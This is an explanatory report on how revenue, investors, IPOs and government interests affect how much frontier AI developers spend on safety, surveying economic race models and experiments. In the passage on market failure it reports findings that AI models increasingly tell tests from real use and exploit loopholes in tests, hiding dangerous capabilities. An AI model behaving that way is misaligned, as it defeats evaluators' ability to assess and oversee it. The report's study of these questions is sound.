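# How profit, tax revenue and state interests affect the weight AI developers give to safety

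## What companies and governments stand to gain, and what safety costs them

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long office tasks. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Safety here means keeping such a model from doing serious harm, whether because somebody misuses it (to attack a power grid, say) or because it acts against its makers' intentions. When developers move fast, they earn more, and governments gain tax revenue, investment and strategic power. Critics claim that these interests lead developers to give safety too little weight while telling the public that their safeguards are adequate. Others reply that an unsafe product is bad business, or that the warnings of danger are themselves a sales pitch. Judging between these views requires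 knowing roughly where the money comes from and how much safety work reduces it.

### How a frontier developer is funded

AI developers spend much of their money on computing power from specialised chips in large data centres, which they need to train models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports of Anthropic's own year-end projections to estimate that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion. The spending included $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Developers have to pay for training before they can sell a model, so they need funding in advance. Google can use its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. According to InterCapital, an investment firm, Amazon agreed in April 2026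 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

AI developers earn their income from subscriptions and from businesses that build the models into their own work. Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. Revenue in the next quarter was $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public), the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that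 a rise of 45% in three months was not good growth.

Investors expect this much because they have already paid for it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and a buyer at that price does badly if revenue doesn't grow. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand but has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power by Mowshowitz's count, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the same pace.

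These commitments explain why accounts of the industry's health seem to disagree. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, with $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and attributes its reported $80 billion loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's value rose. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, writes that revenue at the AI giants is not keeping pace with spending. Anthropic's current sales may well cover its current bills, but it has ordered computing power on the assumption that sales will be several times larger. OpenAI's position looks weaker because its losses were widening in August 2026 as Anthropic overtook it on revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

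Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, September 2026) reports this forecast and concludes that frontier developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment. They must also keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes more cheaply.

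When a company sells shares to the public, more people gain a stake in its growth. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

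OpenAI filed confidential papers for an offering in June 2026 but remains private. An analyst said the company has few other places to look for the capital it needs (quoted in O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November it reportedly raised $11 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Greg Brockman said in December that a listing in 2027 is "most likely" (Lichtenberg 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*).

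### What safety costs

Safety work uses resources that a developer could otherwise sell or put into its next model. Chips that are testing a model for dangerous abilities cannot train its successor at the same time. Setting aside a twentieth of Anthropic's 2025 training budget for safety would have left about $200 million less for training. Staff are the other large expense, because people who can find flaws in a model could usually be improving one instead. Outsiders can seldom tell how much developers spend on computing or staff for safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending has categories for research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, but none for safety.

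A cautious developer also loses some sales. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. Such safeguards commonly work by refusing certain requests, including some from biologists with legitimate purposes. Testing can also delay a release while a rival sells its own model. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it can earn from its most capable models.

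Even a formal commitment to the public may lower a company's share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the shares for that reason.

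The Pentagon is the best-documented case of a refused customer. Anthropic would not give the US military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision on which courts have since disagreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). People may dispute whether the limit on military use was a safety measure or a moral stand, but it lost Anthropic a customer. The company's revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026, when it was $4.8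 billion, to the second, according to Research & Development World.

### What governments want

A government wants tax revenue and economic growth from AI, military and strategic power, which is hard to have if a rival state is home to the best models, and protection for its public. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, named all these aims in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, hoping for "security, opportunity and growth". President Trump was clearer about which comes first in a post that Mills quotes: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He repeated in the post that he would not slow the technology down. The pursuit of revenue, growth and power can crowd out the protection of the public in two ways, neither of which requires bribery. One is fiscal dependence, in which a government relies on one industry for money that its budget has already committed. The other is regulatory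 capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. In the Pentagon dispute, the state that would have to police a dangerous model was also a buyer pressing for fewer limits on one.

### Who bears the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. For example, a hypothetical developer has a model ready for release. Another month of testing would cost it $200 million in profit and lower the chance of a grave accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $50 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the other $45 billion. The testing is therefore worth $500 million to everyone combined (1% of $50 billion), but only $50 million to the company (1% of $5 billion). A company that counts only its own money would skip the testing, even though the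 total benefit exceeds the cost.

Liability law and insurance exist partly to make those who cause such costs pay them, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

A market failure occurs when individually sensible choices give a worse overall result than people could have had. Externalities are one cause, and ignorance is another, because buyers will not pay extra for safety they cannot observe. Findings by Bengio and colleagues suggest that ignorance is a serious problem in AI. It has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If developers cannot be sure how safe their models are, customers have little basis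 for judging.

Governments could in principle correct the market, but they face an "evidence dilemma", as Bengio and colleagues call it, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. The market does give sellers some reason to prevent misuse and malfunctions, because both erode trust and slow adoption.

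### Too little by what standard?

A developer underweights safety if it spends less money, time or computing power on it than it should. By "should", people may mean what the companies would jointly choose, what society would choose, or what the company says it does. These standards differ once we add a rival and a second month to the invented example. Suppose that when one developer waits, most of the $200 million it loses goes to the rival that releases first. If both wait, each loses only $30 million. Customers also lose, because they get the model later.

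| Per company, in millions of dollars | First month of testing | Second month of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided, for everyone | 500 | 200 |
| Part of that harm the company would have borne | 50 | 20 |
| Profit lost if the company waits alone | 200 | 200 |
| Profit lost if its rival waits too | 30 | 30 |
| Loss to customers from the delay | 70 | 70 |

Left to itself, neither company waits, because it would gain $50 million from avoided harm but lose $200 million in profit. The companies are racing, which means developing faster than they would otherwise choose because a rival might get ahead. A developer that waited anyway would be practising unilateral restraint and would lose money. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, both companies would accept the first month of waiting, since each would gain $50 million from avoided harm and lose $30 million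 in profit. They would refuse the second, which would bring each only $20 million for the same loss. Society would benefit from both months, because even the second avoids $200 million of harm at a cost of $100 million to the company and its customers.

Two developers that agree on one month therefore do what they would jointly choose, but less than the two months society would choose. This is true even if they promised one month in writing and kept that promise. A developer that promised nothing would have no promise to break, while one that promised three months and delivered two would break its promise but still do as much as society would choose.

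Each charge also requires different evidence. Showing that a company does less than it says requires the promise and a record of what happened. Showing that it does less than society would choose requires some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and the estimates are very loose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. What the companies would jointly choose depends on what each would do if the others had to do it too, and their own statements are some guide to that. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will carry out the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. That amounts to admitting that competition keeps its safety efforts below the level it would choose jointly with others.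 This position is also convenient for Anthropic, since the rest of the industry may never agree.

### Frameworks, system cards and evaluators

AI developers make most of their safety promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A typical promise is that if tests show a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

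A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can compare the card with the framework to check whether the company kept its promises, but the company wrote both, and the check works only as far as the card is complete and true. This has led to interest in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims. Mills reports distrust of these evaluators too, because some have close ties to the industry and the whole field draws on a shared pool of investors and funders. Companies use frameworks, cards and outside tests to support their assurances, which are statements to the public or officials that the risks are under adequate control.

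### What divides the main views

People who think competition deprives safety work of resources point out that a developer loses more by waiting alone than when everyone waits. Some also doubt that any amount of testing would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled, and that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to build better models.

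People who think that profit rewards safety dispute a different number, the assumption that the invented company bears only a tenth of the damage. They expect courts and customers to make a careless developer pay far more. If the company bore half, the first month of testing would be worth $250 million to it, and it would wait even if its rival did not. Mills counts President Trump among those who make this argument by pointing to civil or criminal liability.

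A more suspicious view is that the warnings themselves serve the companies. Morningstar notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint about the prospectus, saying that Anthropic plays down to investors both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both views could be right if the company speaks differently to different audiences.

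Only governments can impose a common rule on every developer, and sceptics doubt that a government seeking growth and military advantage will want to. Much of this disagreement is about facts: how much of the harm would fall on the company that caused it, whether customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, how much business a cautious developer loses to its rivals, whether companies keep promises that become expensive, and whether states that profit from AI regulate it less.

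## The case that competition for profit leads developers to spend too little on safety

According to this argument, even a careful developer that would like more time to study a dangerous model may release it, because it would lose customers to a rival if it alone waited. In an account of her work by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago said, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes."

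Some heads of AI companies accept the argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI capabilities until safety research and institutions catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts this and notes that each company may hesitate to slow down because it expects a rival to press ahead. The paper also cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Executives' statements are therefore weak evidence, because a company could want limits either for safety or to protect its lead. Economists have instead tried to work out what companies would do if they cared only about their own profit.

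### The original model

Much of this work goes back to a short model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

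A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team gets 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A company's enmity is high when the winner takes the whole market and low when the runner-up still earns well.

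Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all n teams start at the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en).

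With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they choose complete safety. Bova and colleagues used this last result to argue that companies that pledged to give away part of any enormous profit would take fewer risks, because less would depend on which of them won.

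Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

### What a month of delay is worth

Teams in this model choose their level of safety once, and the model leaves out the passage of time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes time by following three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI models more able. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power and lets each developer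 choose how much goes to capability research, and so how fast it moves. A developer can therefore skimp on safety only by moving faster, which leaves less time for safety research.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so a developer that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends more months with models of that level in use, and each month carries some danger. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The "value of a month", V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard when the whole industry takes one month longer, so a V of 1% means a reduction of 0.01.

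At the end, each developer has a business of some value, and one also wins a prize for leading the market. A catastrophe destroys the prize and every developer's business, whoever caused it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | Depends on how fast developers are going |
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Value lost when money arrives a month later | 0.25% |
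| κ | Strength of the contest: a month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, about 1.08 | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain | 0.50 |

Suppose each of the three businesses will be worth $100 billion and the prize is another $300 billion, in keeping with Gan's proportions. While the three are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so each has an expected $200 billion at stake.

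If one developer speeds up and arrives a month before the others, its chance of the prize rises from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth $5 billion. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another $0.5 billion. The two gains total 2.75% of its stake. Going faster also adds danger, but each developer's models carry only a third of the industry's hazard, so the cumulative hazard rises by V/3 when one developer alone saves a month. The developer gives up the month's lead only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%.

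In symbols, the developer compares a hazard of V/N with a gain of r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both by N gives Gan's condition for accepting one more month of delay:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.50 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

Under a common rule all three delay together, so each keeps the same chance of the prize. They lose only the value of getting their money a month sooner and avoid the whole of V, so they accept the month if V ≥ r, which is 0.25%. The threshold for a developer acting alone is much higher, at 8.3%, because it ignores what its speed costs its rivals. At that break-even point, the extra danger costs the developer and each of its rivals $5.5 billion, and the $5 billion the developer gains from better odds is lost by its rivals, whose odds worsen. All three would therefore accept a month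 worth between 0.25% and 8.3% if they acted together, but none would accept it alone, as with the first month of testing in the earlier example of two companies.

Gan then works out how fast the developers would go and how likely a catastrophe would be.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
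| Three developers, if speed did not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The research share under a common rule can be tiny because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period by only four months. By month 69 a developer would own nearly 3,000 times the computing power it started with, so even 0.06% of it would be a lot. Gan's common rule therefore comes close to stopping this research completely while safety research continues and developers accumulate chips. A limit of one extra year, which is probably closer to what any government could enforce, leaves the chance of catastrophe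 at 47%.

The common rule in these results is the one that maximizes the developers' combined earnings. The calculation excludes deaths and losses outside the companies, as well as what customers lose by waiting. By Gan's figures, then, racing developers choose less safety than they would jointly choose for their own financial benefit, regardless of what society would choose.

### How much rests on the inputs

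Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and several come from people who already think the danger is grave. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who doubts that AI can be safely scaled. They are judgments, and no measurements confirm them.

Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and then solved for the strength of the contest, κ, that would produce this split, so κ is not a measurement either. The model is therefore not evidence that developers race at this speed. It shows how strongly the prize must attract them if they do, because the other two reasons for hurrying, earlier money and indifference to rivals' losses, would justify a hurdle of only 0.75%. The fitted value of κ is not extreme, because a developer a year ahead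 of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55% of the time. It could easily lose its lead, much as OpenAI lost its revenue lead to Anthropic in 2026.

The effect is smaller at lower estimates of the danger, but it remains. Gan reran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then accepts a month of delay if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least 1.7 percentage points, which is about seven times the threshold under a common rule, down from 33 times. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but not for a world in which AI is already automating its own development. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because developers would go even faster without any contest. They would still be going faster than they would jointly choose, because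 at a 10% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay at the assumed speed cuts the risk by 0.63 percentage points, more than the 0.25 points a common rule requires.

It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. If speed stopped affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each developer first had to count all the danger it adds, including the danger to its rivals, the chance would fall to 33% with the contest still running, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the total improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm needs only a third as much temptation to take the same risk. Averaging over the two orders, Gan puts the contest's share at 65%, or 44% when the chance of catastrophe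 at full speed is 25%. Competition for profit is thus only part of the problem, and a developer that had to count all the danger it adds would take much less risk even in a fierce market.

The result depends most on whether waiting helps. In Gan's model, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the current models are. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, V would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. A developer that believes it can learn to control powerful models only by building them would estimate V to be much lower than Gan does. It might then race in the belief that racing is justified, and that belief might be correct.

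Finally, each developer in the model picks one speed and keeps to it, and the model excludes what the developer earns from customers along the way. Real developers have to cover their expenses during those 69 months. A long delay would cost a company with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's far more than a discount rate of 0.25% a month implies.

### More companies, and racing at a loss

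A different model supports Gan's result that each developer races harder when there are more developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

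Gan gives each additional developer its own computing power instead of dividing up a fixed amount. The hurdle for a month of delay is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. These figures assume that the total danger is fixed and that newcomers take over part of it. If each newcomer instead adds as much danger as each existing developer, developers may individually slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers. Armstrong and colleagues found a clearer exception. Extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Competition also raises spending on safety in one model of the AI supply chain. More competitors commonly mean more danger in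 these models, but the result depends on what the companies are competing over.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that companies may race even when they expect to lose by it. A company can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size every company expects a loss and races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that they do so "because other firms are racing," and a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part.

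A hypothetical example shows how it can be rational for a company to race even when catastrophe is likely. Three companies race for a prize of $100 billion, with a 60% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company $100 billion, whether or not it raced. A company that races has a one-in-three chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected winnings are about $13 billion and its expected loss from catastrophe is $60 billion, so overall it expects to lose $47 billion. If it quits, the other two continue, perhaps a little more carefully, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 55%. The company then expects to lose $55 billion. It therefore does better by racing, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

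Competitive pressure would explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to develop AGI. Bueno de Mesquita also concluded that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because a limit on everyone relieves them of the pressure to keep up. In the model, restricting companies' resources always delays AGI but does not always reduce the chance of doom, because the effect of resources on that chance reverses at a critical market size. In a market with few companies, extra resources may make them safer, because they can afford to spend more on safety as well as speed, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

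*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the same reasoning to its limit and concludes that waiting has effectively no value. Economists usually expect a company to delay an irreversible investment that could go badly wrong, and to delay longer the worse the possible outcome. But waiting protects a company only from its own mistakes. If a rival's mistake would ruin it too, it faces that ruin whether it goes first or second, so only the prize affects the choice. The conclusion is too strong for today's market because it assumes that the winner takes everything and the second developer gets nothing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money at valuations above $1 trillion in the same year. People who expect AGI to give its first owner a permanent advantage would answer that today's market is a poor guide to the market for AGI.

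### When rivals can hold back without a rule

Many accounts of the race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this leaves out two things: racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, and those who favour it may overestimate what the winner gains. Once an actor considers the opponent's reaction, racing may not serve its own interest.

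Fudenberg and Koh worked out when competition for profit leads two companies to give safety too little weight, if each can observe and respond to the other. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the leading model is no more advanced than safety can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

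When both companies race, they advance faster than safety by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both had kept pace with safety. If the hazard is below this gain in profit growth, both do better by racing, and companies that start level cannot sustain permanent restraint. A company whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth by slowing down, a larger amount because the rival gains ground on it. Slowing down against such a rival is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. If the hazard is between the two figures, each company will hold back if the other does and race if the other races.

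In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two figures are 0.5 and 1.0, and the hazard is 0.9. Two companies that start level each get 0.40 for every unit of profit they start with if they pace together, and about 0.345 if they race. But a company slightly in front that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, a little less than if it had raced too. The companies can therefore get stuck in a race even though both would do better by pacing together.

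In the better outcome, each company paces its development because the other would start to race if it stopped doing so. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and developers often have unreleased models that are more capable than the ones they sell. If rivals learn of a model only when it is released, a company can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, inside the companies to report on unreleased models. By this reasoning, Anthropic's promise to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals do would make it easier for them to trust a truce with it, but a truce also requires the rivals' work to be visible.

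Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model act only once. A team that sees a close rival behind it can respond only by cutting safety. Companies that compete repeatedly can use the same information to punish a rival that cheats, which discourages cheating. AI developers release models several times a year, so repeated competition seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them believes that the next model will decide the contest.

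Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh, partly because developers in Gan's model cannot change speed in response to one another. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, and that one developer's restraint achieves far less than a common rule. Neither model shows which description fits the industry. Fudenberg and Koh include only two companies, and watching four or five rivals would be harder. Their companies also agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real ones may not. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% will struggle to keep a truce with one that thinks the chance is negligible, because the second has no reason to fear the race that is supposed to deter it from breaking the truce. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and executives who also cared about everyone else's losses would find restraint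 easier.

### The race as an experiment

The models describe people who calculate well, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on real people playing a race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

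The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who had won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The more often that player had chosen Unsafe, the more likely the setback was. For players who had chosen it every time, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

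At the highest risk level, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But if one player stayed Safe throughout, the other could choose Unsafe just once, take the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and expect 99 points. Both players therefore had a strong incentive to break a tie.

The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance were wrong. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. According to a caption in the paper, players in that group took fewer risks than the others, but the paper's regressions suggest they took more.

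The findings that gave the paper its title came from looking through the data afterwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe, this raised the odds by about 80%. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this second finding is weaker than the title suggests. It is clearest when both players had just chosen Safe, and even then it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that those ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. The response to an opponent's behaviour is the more dependable result, and it fits the models in which companies race because others do.

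A game like this can show that people in a race attend to their rival and may neglect the size of the danger, even when their own money is at stake. It cannot show that competition made them careless, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group. It also doesn't test the central claim about externalities, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by a developer would mostly harm other people. Companies also have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations, and they make such decisions over months rather than moments. To find the same behaviour in companies, researchers would have to examine their records, for instance to see whether they shorten their tests after a rival's release.

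*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven AI models in place of the people. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models varied much less from one race to the next than people did.

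The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front. When the prompt described an executive with a large appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was in front. Some models probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could recall the rules 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe choices varied between zero and about a third when they changed the story around the same rules.

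## The case that profit gives developers reason to be safe

Most models of racing between AI developers leave out customers, who can refuse to buy a product that misbehaves. In 2026, an interviewer at Stanford asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whether safety and revenue were in tension. She replied that most businesses do not want unsafe models. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*.

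A company that builds a model into its service is responsible for what the model does. Air Canada lost a case in 2024 because its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. A buyer with that experience will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, or will change supplier. A serious accident can also bring lawsuits against the developer and new regulation for the whole industry. On this view, skimping on safety is bad business, and a developer that does it will lose customers to its rivals.

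### Safety as part of the product

Much of what developers call safety work also makes a model more useful. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Developers use it both to stop models from insulting users or helping with crimes and to make them follow instructions, so a developer that cared only about sales would still have adopted it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that was not.

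In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes the same point about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Customers hesitate to give an unreliable model important work in fields such as finance, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects developers to spend considerably on this kind of safety because competition is fierce.

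Anthropic has tried to make caution a selling point. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei argues that the company's way of competing can start a "race to the top" on safety. If customers prefer the more careful developer, the others have to copy its precautions to win them back.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that profit gives developers reason to be safe. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, written when the company was worth $183 billion, credits its focus on safety with helping it win over big business. But Anthropic's models were also among the most capable on the market, and sales figures don't show whether customers chose them for their ability or their safety. A fair test would need two models of equal ability and price, only one of which was safe.

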